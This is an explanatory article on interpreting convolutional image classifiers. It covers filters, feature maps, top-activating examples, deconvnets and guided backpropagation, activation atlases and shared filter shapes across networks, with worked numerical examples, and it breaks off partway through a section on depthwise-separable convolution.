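# Visualising activations, filters and distilled networks to explain deep-learning models

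## What there is to look at inside a network

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers, often millions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them example by example until the network's answers are right often enough to be useful. A person who reads the table learns almost nothing about why the network labels one photograph "husky" and another "wolf".

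Researchers have several ways to try to make such a network understandable. They can display what its parts do on chosen inputs, or show the pattern each part responds to, by drawing its weights or generating an image that activates it. They can also train a much smaller network to imitate the large one (knowledge distillation) and examine the smaller one. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the subject, points out that the literature on these visualisations concentrates on image recognition. Most of it also deals with one design, the convolutional network. That design is old but not obsolete. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) still introduces it before the transformer, the newer design behind language models, when presenting deep learning for perception.

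### Layers, weights and units

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, computes new ones and passes them on. The computing elements inside a layer are its units (neurons), and a single unit does very little. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and usually puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. What comes out is one number, the unit's activation on that input:

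activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The kink at zero makes the function non-linear, which deep networks need because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Without a non-linear step, a hundred layers could compute no more than one.

Training changes the weights and biases. After training they stay fixed, and only the activations vary from one input to the next. Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Because the function is differentiable, a researcher can calculate how much any score or unit's activation would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Several methods for looking inside a network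 depend on that calculation.

### A convolution by hand

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an open textbook, calculates that connecting every unit to every pixel of a one-megapixel photograph would take a billion weights for a layer of only 1,000 units, and 10¹² for a layer with one unit per pixel. If every unit uses the same weights, regardless of its position in the image, the second figure drops to about 4 million. If each unit is also connected only to nearby pixels, a few hundred weights are enough. A layer with both restrictions is a convolutional layer, and the small grid of weights that it slides across the image is a filter, or kernel.

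Take a filter with three identical rows and lay it over two patches of a grey image, in which 0 is black and 1 is white:

```
   filter        edge patch     uniform patch
 -1   0   1       0  0  1          1  1  1
 -1   0   1       0  0  1          1  1  1
 -1   0   1       0  0  1          1  1  1
```

The filter multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the results. On the edge patch, each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows give 3. On the uniform patch, each row gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the total is 0. A uniform patch of any brightness gives 0, because the left column cancels the right one. A horizontal edge, with two black rows above a white one, also gives 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges. Intel's reference guide to its image-processing library lists the same grid as the vertical Prewitt filter.

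Some details of this toy case also appear in real networks. If the edge is reversed, so that each row reads (1, 0, 0), the sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. This unit responds when the patch goes from dark to light, left to right, and detecting a light-to-dark edge requires another filter with the signs flipped. The original filter's middle column has zero weights, so a patch with rows (0, 1, 1) also scores 3, as does a soft gradient with rows (0, 0.5, 1). An observer cannot tell from an activation of 3 which of those patches produced it.

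Now slide the filter along a strip three pixels high whose every row reads 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. It fits in four positions and gives 0, 3, 3, 0. Slide it over a whole image and the results form a grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image has a dark-to-light vertical edge. (Mathematicians would call this operation cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the filter first. With learned filters the difference has no effect on the output, and the field says "convolution" regardless.)

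A network learns its filters during training, so nobody has to design them. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* applies a two-weight edge detector, (1, −1), to a small black-and-white image, then trains a new layer from random weights using only the image and the resulting feature map. In one run, the layer's weights after ten rounds of correction were (1.04, −0.93), close to the original pair. Training a full network uses the same kind of correction, except that the error comes from the network's final answer and no one knows beforehand what the filters should be.

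### Channels, receptive fields and class scores

A colour image has three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, so a filter needs a slice of weights for each. A convolutional layer also applies many filters, and each produces a feature map of its own. All the units that apply one filter, at every position, make up a channel. In full, the sum at position (i, j) in output channel d is

H[i, j, d] = Σₐ Σ_b Σ_c V[a, b, c, d] · X[i + a, j + b, c]

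where X holds the incoming numbers, c runs over the incoming channels, a and b run over the small offsets that the filter covers, and V holds the weights. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 of them, and anyone can print those as a tiny coloured square. The same size of filter on top of a layer with 256 channels has 2,304 weights, arranged in 256 slices that correspond to no colours at all. Drawing filters is easy at the bottom of a network and gets much harder above it.

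A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it, and this region grows with depth. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a first-layer unit depends on at most a 3×3 patch of the image, a second-layer unit on 5×5 and a third-layer unit on 7×7. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence within the field falls away from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so only a fraction of the theoretical area has a substantial effect.

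Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained the network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* on 1.2 million photographs. It had five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. The last of these had 1,000 outputs, one for each class in the data. According to *Learned Features*, InceptionV1, which appears in much of the visualisation literature, has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers. The chapter also describes a progression that recurs in such networks, from edges and simple textures in the first layers, through more complex patterns, to objects and parts of objects in the last convolutional layers.

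The final outputs are the class scores, or logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score S and divides by the total:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Class scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the top score stays at 2 and the other two fall to −1 and −2, the top probability rises to 94%, even though the evidence for that class has not changed. An image can therefore raise a class's probability just by looking unlike the other classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used scores rather than probabilities when they made images of a class.

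### Activations, weights and the function

"What is inside the network" can mean its activations, its weights or its input-output function. The activations are the values it computes for one input. The weights are the values it stores between inputs. The input-output function is the rule by which the whole network assigns class scores to every possible image.

A network's weights are easily confused with the function it computes. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) complain that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its learned parameter values, and propose viewing it more abstractly as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. Many sets of weights can implement the same function. For example, shuffling the units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the table of weights but leaves every output the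 same. Knowing the function therefore does not tell us what the units do.

Methods for explaining networks examine different parts of them. Displaying activations shows how a network responds to particular inputs, and any claim about other inputs is a guess based on those. Drawing a filter shows its weights directly, but not how the rest of the network uses the filter's output. To make a unit's preferred image, researchers search for an input that activates the unit strongly, a process that uses all the weights between the pixels and that unit. The image shows one peak in the unit's response, but not how the unit responds to inputs that activate it less strongly.

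Basic distillation aims to reproduce only a network's function. The small network (the student) trains on the outputs of the large one (the teacher), without using the teacher's internal units. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) distinguishes behavioural correctness, where the outputs match, from mechanistic correctness, which concerns the inner workings. A student could agree with its teacher on every test image and still compute its answers differently. Studying the student is therefore useful for explaining a network that behaves like the teacher, but it may not show how the teacher itself works.

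### A question about a unit, a question about a decision

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) divides the field another way, into feature visualisation and attribution. Feature visualisation aims to show what a unit, or some other part of the network, responds to across inputs. Attribution aims to identify which part of a particular example, such as which pixels in a photograph, was responsible for the network's response.

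Heat maps of pixel importance (saliency maps) answer the question about the decision. Imagine a classifier whose score for "dog" is 4 times the brightness of one pixel plus 0.5 times the brightness of another. A small change to the first pixel moves the score eight times as far as the same change to the second, so the size of the weight serves as a measure of importance. A deep network is not a plain weighted sum, but close to any given image it behaves approximately like one:

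S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at the image in question

Simonyan and colleagues compute w with a single backward pass through the network, take the largest absolute value over each pixel's three colours, and display the result as a map. To test whether the maps show where objects are, they used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. The maps evidently do locate objects, if roughly. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but they had trained their network only on class labels, without any boxes.

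A heat map shows which parts of an image mattered to the network, but not what the network detected there. If the area over a dog's head is bright, the network may be responding to ears, fur or a collar. Visualising a single unit can show what it responds to, but even a convincing picture does not establish that the unit played any part in classifying a particular photograph. Example photographs can also leave it unclear what a unit responds to. *Learned Features* describes a channel whose strongest examples all contain a dog and a tennis ball, so the channel could be responding to the dog, the ball or the combination.

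### What a good explanation has to do

An explanation of a unit should predict how the unit behaves on inputs that were not used to produce the explanation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe the goal as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. This approximation must cover inputs that do not activate the unit as well as those that do. Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

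| Proposed label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap (both ÷ either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" fits the pictures that activate the unit as well as "pet" does, and "dog" passes if the only check is whether dogs activate it. The overlap score picks out "pet" because it penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. This matters in practice because, according to the same paper, perhaps the most common test is to show people a unit's strongest examples and ask whether a label fits, and that test accepts "animal". Only five of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues examined passed two basic checks for both kinds of error. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic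 Interpretability* (2025) adds a requirement of stability, meaning that a different set of test images should lead to the same explanation.

A unit can respond reliably to dog ears even if nothing later in the network uses it, so predicting when a unit responds is not enough to show what it contributes. An account of its contribution should also be tested by ablation, which means setting the unit to zero, or to some neutral value, and seeing what changes. If the unit helps the network recognise dogs, removing it should lower the scores for dogs and leave those for trucks mostly unchanged, though removing one unit may change little when several do the same job. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly calls for accounts of a network's mechanisms to be causal and falsifiable. Removing part of a distilled student shows what the student depends on but does not test the teacher.

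People also have to be able to use the visualisations. *Learned Features* calculates that showing eight positive and negative images for each InceptionV1 channel would take more than 50,000 pictures, which is too many for anyone to absorb. The chapter also warns of the opposite problem, in which a reader sees that one unit responds to daisies and believes they understand the network.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, finds no accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful, and cautions that hand-picked successes do not show that anyone understands a unit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) questions whether a network has only one mechanistic explanation, and recommends stricter causal criteria and an explicit statement of what the explanation is for. Stating the purpose seems sensible whether or not the explanation is unique, because an engineer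 hunting for a faulty filter and a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis need to know different things about the same network.

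## Displaying activations: feature maps, top examples and atlases

The most direct way to look inside a network is to run it on an input and display its units' outputs. There are too many outputs to read in full, so the methods below summarise them, each summarising more and losing more detail than the one before.

### The feature maps of one image

A feature map has the same layout as the photograph, so a program can draw each activation as a shade of grey and arrange a layer's maps in a grid. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, does this for a small network that tells cats from dogs. The code builds a second model that takes the same photograph but returns the outputs of all nine convolutional and pooling layers. A max-pooling layer shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The first layer produces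 32 maps of 178 × 178 numbers, and the last convolutional layer produces 512 maps of 7 × 7.

Activations have no natural brightness, so the code rescales each map separately. It subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by 64, adds 128 and clips the result to the range 0 to 255. An activation one standard deviation above its map's mean always becomes 192, whether it is 0.2 in a map with a mean and standard deviation of 0.1 or 20 in a map where both are 10. Readers can therefore compare brightness within a map but not between maps, since a channel that barely responds can look as bright as one with much larger activations.

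Feature maps from early layers are usually easy to recognise. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Looking at activations*, show a handwritten digit passing through LeNet, a small network from 1998. The first layer's maps show edges, but those after the second convolution are already hard to interpret. In a 152-layer network, the deep maps contain blobs that might mark parts of an object. Fleuret attributes the difficulty to networks distributing their representation over many channels, so that a single channel usually has no clear meaning.

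Some channels are exceptions, and moving the input makes them easier to find. With *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released a tool that draws every layer's activations live from a webcam. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-classification competition. The tool shows its fifth convolutional layer as 256 maps of 13 × 13, tiled 16 by 16 in arbitrary order. When a user sat in front of the camera, channel 151 lit up over the face and continued to do so as the face's scale, pose and lighting changed. It also responded to a cat and to photographs of lions. None of the 1,000 training classes is "face", so the network had learned to detect faces only because they help to identify other things. Yosinski and colleagues also found channels for text, flowers and fruit, and were surprised that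 the later convolutional layers were so "local", with one channel per recognisable thing. They add that not all channels correspond to natural parts, which is consistent with Fleuret's view of the typical channel.

The live display also revealed instability that a still image would have hidden. When the camera showed none of the 1,000 classes, camera noise alone made the class probabilities fluctuate, although Yosinski and colleagues had expected them to stay low and steady. Activations in the two fully connected layers below also fluctuated, but the face and text detectors in the fifth layer stayed steady, so the instability arose near the end of the network.

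Researchers are still building live displays, mostly for teaching. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) draws the activations of a small fully connected network as it trains, along with the weight changes and each unit's current equation. In a study with 31 participants, it had the highest usability score of the seven tools compared (80.97 on a standard scale), and over 70% of participants said it substantially increased their sense of how transparent training is. Both results measure users' impressions of the tool, and users can find a display clear but still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

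A feature map shows where a channel responds in one image, but the viewer has to guess what it responds to. People labelled channel 151 a "face detector" only after trying many faces and many other things.

### Top-activating examples

A researcher can run the network on a whole dataset, rather than on objects held up to a camera, and find the images that activate a unit most strongly. For a convolutional channel, the program records the highest value in each image's feature map and keeps the few images where that value is largest. The position of the highest value shows where to crop each image. If a first layer has 7 × 7 filters that move two pixels at a time, then (counting from zero and ignoring padding) the unit in column 10 depends on pixel columns 20 to 26. Applying the same arithmetic layer by layer gives larger crops for deeper layers.

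These pictures are real inputs that the network responded to, and finding them requires no tuning. But they come from the extreme tail of the unit's activations. Nine images out of 50,000 are 0.018% of the data. Suppose a unit outputs between 6 and 12 for dog faces, between 3 and 5 for flowers and 0 for everything else. If the dataset contains at least nine dog faces, the top nine images will never include a flower, even if thousands of flowers activate the unit.

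Yosinski and colleagues found a similar channel. The nine images that most strongly activate channel 2 of their network's fifth layer all show dog faces, but on webcam input the channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Someone who looked only at the top nine would have labelled it a dog-face detector. Limited data can mislead in the same way. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the images in a dataset may not cover everything a unit responds to, and that a set of strong examples does not necessarily form a coherent summary.

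O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, built a test case with a known answer. They trained a small convolutional network to classify white shapes on a black background, and arranged the training data so that position indicated the shape in about 60% of the images: squares on the left, ovals in the middle, hearts on the right. They then ranked images by the activation of the output unit for "square". The top six were all large squares and showed no sign of a preference for the left. Six images picked at random from around the point where the activation changes sign consisted of three other shapes on the left, one square on the left and two squares elsewhere. In the middle of the range, therefore, being on the left could make up for not being a square, and the response to a square could be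 weaker if it was not on the left.

Six images are a small sample, and the experiment concerns an output unit whose intended meaning was known in advance. But the same group also put the idea to practical use on two benchmarks with known shortcuts, one of faces and one of birds. They clustered the images whose activations were near zero and used them to retrain the network so that it relied less on the shortcut.

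To sample across the whole range, a researcher can divide the activations into bands of equal width and draw a few images at random from each, along with some for which the unit outputs zero. In the invented example above, the band from 3 to 5 would be full of flowers. Sampling at equal steps in rank would work less well, because many units output zero for most images, and those images would make up most of the sample. However, middling examples are harder to interpret, and O'Mahony and colleagues note that theirs may include mislabelled and atypical images.

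Most recent work still relies on the top-ranked images, but uses a model to inspect them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ran vision models on 50,000 images, collected the top 20 for each sampled unit, and gave them to a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text), along with heat maps of where the unit responded. The vision-language model judged whether a single visual feature explained all 20 images or whether the unit was polysemantic. The study also varied the number of images and checked the judgements with a held-out prediction task. Without such a check, a judgement of "one feature" applies only to the 0.04% of images that activate the unit most strongly, and a unit like the one for dog faces and flowers could be mistaken for a single-feature unit.

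Researchers now also apply the method to features learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope these entries, called features, will be easier to interpret than units. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies one to the activations of image patches in a vision transformer, and treats each feature as a hypothesis to test in a controlled experiment. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), people interpret such features by looking at the images that activate them most strongly. One feature's images showed several species of gull and had all their visual concepts in common, but a second feature's images did not have all theirs in common. The problem of the tail remains, since a feature, like a unit,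 can respond weakly to images of a different kind from those that activate it most strongly.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

A cropped photograph contains a lot that may not affect the unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to remove such content by running the network in reverse from a single activation. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, reuses the filters of the network under study and needs no training.

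The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass. At each max-pooling layer the program records a "switch", the position in each window that held the largest value. The researcher then picks one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and works down through three steps that repeat until the signal reaches the pixels:

1. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros elsewhere in the window.
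2. Rectify: set negative values to zero, since the forward activations were never negative.
3. Filter: convolve with the same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This amounts to stamping down a copy of each filter, multiplied by the value at that position.

The vertical-edge filter from the previous section, with rows (−1, 0, 1), can serve as an example. On a strip whose rows read 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, it gave 0, 3, 3, 0. Max pooling over pairs turns this into 3, 3, and the switches record that the first 3 came from position 2 and the second from position 3. Examining the first pooled unit means setting the second to zero. Unpooling then gives 0, 3, 0, 0, and rectifying changes nothing. Placing a copy of the filter, multiplied by 3, at position 2 makes every row of the reconstruction 0, −3, 0, 3, 0, 0. With zero drawn as mid-grey, this is a dark stripe followed by a light one, so the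 display shows an edge and roughly where it was. The location comes from the switch, so if the largest value had been at position 1, the stripes would have appeared one pixel further left for the same activation of 3.

Zeiler and Fergus projected the top nine activations for each of many channels and set them beside the cropped photographs. For one fifth-layer channel, the photographs had little in common, but the projections all showed the grass behind the objects. To check that the projections matched what activated a channel, they slid a grey square across three test images. When the square covered the region shown in the projection, the channel's activity dropped sharply. The same test showed that the strongest channel's response and the class score can depend on different parts of an image. In a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to lettering on the bodywork,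 but the class score depended most on the wheel.

They also used the display to redesign a network. In AlexNet's first layer they saw filters for very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Projections from the second layer showed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. They traced the aliasing to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They shrank those filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. On validation images, the network's top prediction was then wrong 38.4% of the time, down from 40.5% in their copy of AlexNet. Its top five predictions missed the correct class 16.5% of the time, down from 18.1%.

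Looking at pictures led to this gain, but the experiment does not show that the diagnosis was right. They made both changes together, and halving the step gives the first layer about four times as many positions to compute, which might help for other reasons. The first layer's filters can also be seen without a deconvnet.

A deeper problem concerns what the projections depend on. Simonyan and colleagues noticed that a deconvnet is nearly the same calculation as the gradient behind a saliency map, and differs only at the ReLU. The gradient passes a signal down through a ReLU if the unit was active on the way up. The deconvnet passes it if the signal itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which requires both and gives sharper pictures. For four units with invented values:

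| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU on the way up | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from above | 5 | 4 | −6 | −7 |
| Passed down by the gradient | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Passed down by the deconvnet | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed down by guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gradient keeps negative signals, which are the evidence against whatever the researcher has chosen to explain.

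In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the choice of unit affects the projected image. They ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house and recorded the switches and which units were active. Then they projected back from the most active unit, from a different unit picked at random, and from a random mixture of all units. The results barely differed, particularly when projecting from the deepest layer. Most of the picture came from the information recorded during the forward pass, which depends on the photograph rather than the chosen unit. They also used the projections to cut foreground objects out of images. The deconvnet's overlap with the correct outline was 48%, hardly better than the 46% they got by assuming a fixed blob in the middle, while plain gradients reached 57%.

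*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation can redraw the input whichever class the researcher asks about, even in an untrained network. Take a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and many filters. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that responded positively to a given image patch y and adds them up with positive weights. A random filter w is equally likely to point in any direction, but among filters with w·y > 0, the components perpendicular to y cancel and the average points along y. The sum therefore reproduces the patch. The true gradient mixes positive and negative weights, so the filters cancel and leave only noise. A deconvnet without max pooling also yields noise, because it does not select filters by whether they responded. With max pooling,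 it behaves much like guided backpropagation, since the switches tend to select filters that responded.

The proof assumes random weights, so Nie and colleagues also tested VGG-16, a trained network, on a photograph of a tabby cat. The saliency map changed greatly from one class score to another, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), also lists the failure to distinguish between classes as a weakness of both deconvnet and guided backpropagation.

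So a projection's sharpness is not evidence that the projection explains the unit. The images Zeiler and Fergus chose for their strong activations are still informative, as is the crop, and their grey-square test did not rely on the projections' fine detail. But the claim that a channel detects grass needs a separate check, such as painting out the grass and seeing whether the activation falls.

### Maps of many activations

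All the displays so far deal with one image or one unit at a time. A layer's response to an image, or to one position in it, is a list of perhaps 512 activations, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Given many images, a researcher can check which of their points lie close together. Showing this on a page requires an algorithm that places the points in two dimensions.

Fleuret explains the best-known method, t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008. It converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours, using a bell curve in the original space and a curve with heavier tails on the page:

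p(j|i) ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

q(i, j) ∝ 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Here x is a point's original position and y its position on the page. The algorithm moves the y's to make the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible. The user sets the "perplexity", roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm chooses each σᵢ to match. UMAP, published in 2018, is a later method with a similar purpose.

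The formula shows why distances on such a map are unreliable. With σ = 1, points at distances 1, 3 and 6 get values of 0.61, 0.011 and 0.000000015 before scaling. The value at distance 6 is already so close to zero that almost nothing in the algorithm pushes a pair at distance 60 any further apart on the map. Nearby points on the map are often true neighbours, but the gap between two clusters says little about how different they are. Since σᵢ adapts to the local density, a tight cluster and a loose one can also appear about the same size. t-SNE can distort neighbourhoods too. When Fleuret applied it to a rolled-up sheet of points, it unrolled the sheet with most neighbourhoods intact but left some of it sheared.

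Layouts are more useful for comparing layers. Fleuret laid out a set of small photographs from ten classes using the activations at successive layers of a 66-layer network. The classes are thoroughly mixed in the raw pixels and gradually separate in later layers. Handwritten digits already form clusters in the raw pixels, so clusters in a later layer are not necessarily produced by the network.

A scatter of dots does not show what the points have in common. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaced the dots with pictures. They made their atlas of InceptionV1 as follows:

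1. Run a million ImageNet training images through the network and, for each, keep the activations at one random position in the chosen layer.
2. Lay out the million points in two dimensions with UMAP.
3. Draw a grid over the layout and average the activations in each cell.
4. Render each average as an image, by searching for an input that produces similar activations (a later section covers how).

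They also labelled each cell with the class it most supports. To estimate a cell's support for a class, they multiplied each activation by the rate at which the class score would change with that activation, then added up the products. In a middle layer, the atlas has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground and water, with gradual transitions between them.

Carter and colleagues used the atlas to make specific guesses about how the network confuses classes. To compare two classes, they plotted each cell further left or right depending on which class it supported more. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", a cell on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, but the class it supported most was "steam locomotive". They inferred that the network was using locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", a pattern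 on the shark side also strongly supported "baseball", apparently because a baseball's red stitching on white leather resembles teeth around a pink mouth.

The researchers tested these guesses by editing photographs. A small baseball pasted into a picture of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Noodles pasted beside a frying pan had a weaker effect in pushing the answer towards "wok", which fits the plot, where the noodles lay nearer the middle. The researchers then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The answer changed to the predicted class for about two in five images, or about one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise for comparison, to check that a patch was not merely covering up evidence for the original class.

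This display has the best supporting evidence of any in this section, because people used what they saw in a picture to predict how the network would behave on new inputs. However, the group chose the comparisons by hand, used only one network, and reports that not every comparison reveals such a patch. A successful patch also shows only that baseballs raise the shark score. Showing that the shared detector is the reason would require an ablation.

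An atlas also loses a good deal of information. Carter and colleagues warn that it contains only what the sampled images activated, and that its layout depends on the algorithm's settings. Averaging can also hide differences. If half the points in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), the cell shows (2, 2), which no image produced. The atlas does not show how activations combine, and similar regions land in different places from one layer to the next, so two atlases are hard to compare. Carter and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering instead of a grid over UMAP, but rejected it because the pictures looked worse. Appearance is a reasonable basis for choosing an illustration, but it does not show which version is more faithful to the network.

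*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses UMAP to arrange the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders for vision models, and colours each entry by how patchy its activation map is. Entries with smooth maps correspond to concepts that extend over neighbouring patches of an image. Every standard autoencoder tested had too few smooth entries and too many patchy ones, and so split concepts that should have stayed whole. A version trained to take account of position improved one measure of how well codes follow the regions of an image from 15.5 to 25.9. The paper calculates these results from the codes and activation maps, so they do not depend on the UMAP layout.

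## Canonical filters: the shapes that separately trained networks share

Every display in the previous section depends on which images the researcher ran through the network. Researchers can examine a filter's weights without running any images, so they can compare filters directly between networks trained on different data or from different starting weights. In several kinds of convolutional network, a small set of shapes recurs. Canonical filters like these would make networks easier to explain, since anyone who understood a handful of shapes would know what thousands of filters do to their inputs. The evidence for them is good in some network designs and limited in others, and they account for less of what a network learns than one might expect.

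### Edges and colours in the first layer

First-layer filters are easy to print as small colour images. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, describe the usual result, familiar since AlexNet: some filters look like Gabor functions and others like blobs of colour. A Gabor function is a patch of stripes that fades out from its centre:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ), with u = x cos θ + y sin θ

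Here σ sets the size of the patch, λ the width of the stripes, θ their direction and φ their position. With σ = 1, λ = 4, θ = 0 and φ = −90°, the three weights in the middle of the central row are −0.61, 0 and 0.61. These are 0.61 times the weights (−1, 0, 1) in each row of the vertical-edge filter from the first section. The rows above and below have the same pattern with smaller weights. Changing θ rotates the filter so that it responds to edges in other directions. A colour-blob filter's weights vary little from one position to the next but differ between its three slices, for instance positive for red and negative for green.

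Printing filters stops working above the first layer, partly because of the number of slices, but also because what each slice applies to varies between networks. In the first layer, a filter's first slice applies to red in every network. In the second layer, slice 17 applies to whatever channel 17 of the first layer detects, which depends on the network's random starting weights and may change if the network is trained again. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, describe the deeper weights as expressed in a random basis, meaning that the axes along which they are measured differ from one training run to the next. Filters in two networks could therefore do the same job without having a single slice in common.

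The positions within a slice do not have this problem, because the left column of a slice applies to the left side of the receptive field in every channel of every network.

### Averaging over the channels

Guth and Ménard use this difference to compare filters at any depth. They treat each slice of a filter as a list of k² weights, 49 for a 7×7 slice, and calculate how the weights at each pair of positions vary together across all the slices in a layer. If the slices average to zero, the resulting k² × k² covariance matrix is

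C = (1/N) Σ w wᵀ

where w is one slice written as a column and N is the number of slices. Reordering the channels only reorders the sum, so it leaves C unchanged. The eigenvectors of C are patterns of weights that vary independently of each other, and each one's eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along it.

For example, suppose a layer has four two-weight slices: (2, −1), (−2, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The square of each weight averages (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and the product of the two weights averages −2. The matrix of these averages, with rows (2.5, −2) and (−2, 2.5), has eigenvectors (1, −1), with eigenvalue 4.5, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.5. So 90% of the variation is a difference between neighbouring positions, although no slice is an exact multiple of (1, −1).

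Guth and Ménard applied the method to VGG-11, a standard network with eight convolutional layers. A small number of eigenvectors dominated, and from the second layer on, the leading ones looked the same in every layer except that they grew slightly wider with depth. The first layer had a different set. The patterns visibly corresponded across filter sizes of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7, and across networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of much smaller photographs. Some neighbouring eigenvectors swapped ranks when their eigenvalues were close. Even a network trained on random labels, which it could only memorise, produced the same set with slight distortions.

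Training must create this structure, because independent random weights have no preferred eigenvectors. But some of the agreement may result from simple symmetries, even when the slices themselves differ. In the two-weight example, the eigenvectors are (1, −1) and (1, 1) for any correlated slices in which both positions vary equally. Similarly, in larger filters, if a pattern and its mirror image are equally common among the slices, each eigenvector with a distinct eigenvalue must be either symmetric or antisymmetric. Guth and Ménard cite proposals that symmetries in the data determine parts of a network's weights. Shared eigenvectors therefore do not establish that networks share individual filters. In the example, (1, −1) was an eigenvector even though no slice matched it.

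### Depthwise-separable convolution

Some networks keep the spatial filters separate from the mixing of channels, which makes individual filters readable at every depth. In a shorter form of the first section's formula, output channel i of an ordinary convolution is

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ∗ Xⱼ

where Xⱼ is the feature map of input channel j, ∗ stands for sliding a filter over it, and Kᵢⱼ is a separate slice for every pair of input and output channels. A depthwise-separable convolution computes

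Yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ)

Each input channel now has a single spatial filter, Kⱼ, and each weight Wᵢⱼ is one number. The network first filters each channel separately (the depthwise step), then forms weighted sums of the results at each position (the pointwise step). This is an ordinary convolution in which all the slices that apply to one input channel must have the same shape and can differ only in strength and sign.

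The restriction saves a great many weights. With C channels in and out, an ordinary layer of k × k filters has k²C² weights, and a depthwise-separable one has k²C + C². For 7×7 filters and 96 channels:

- ordinary: 49 × 96² = 451,584
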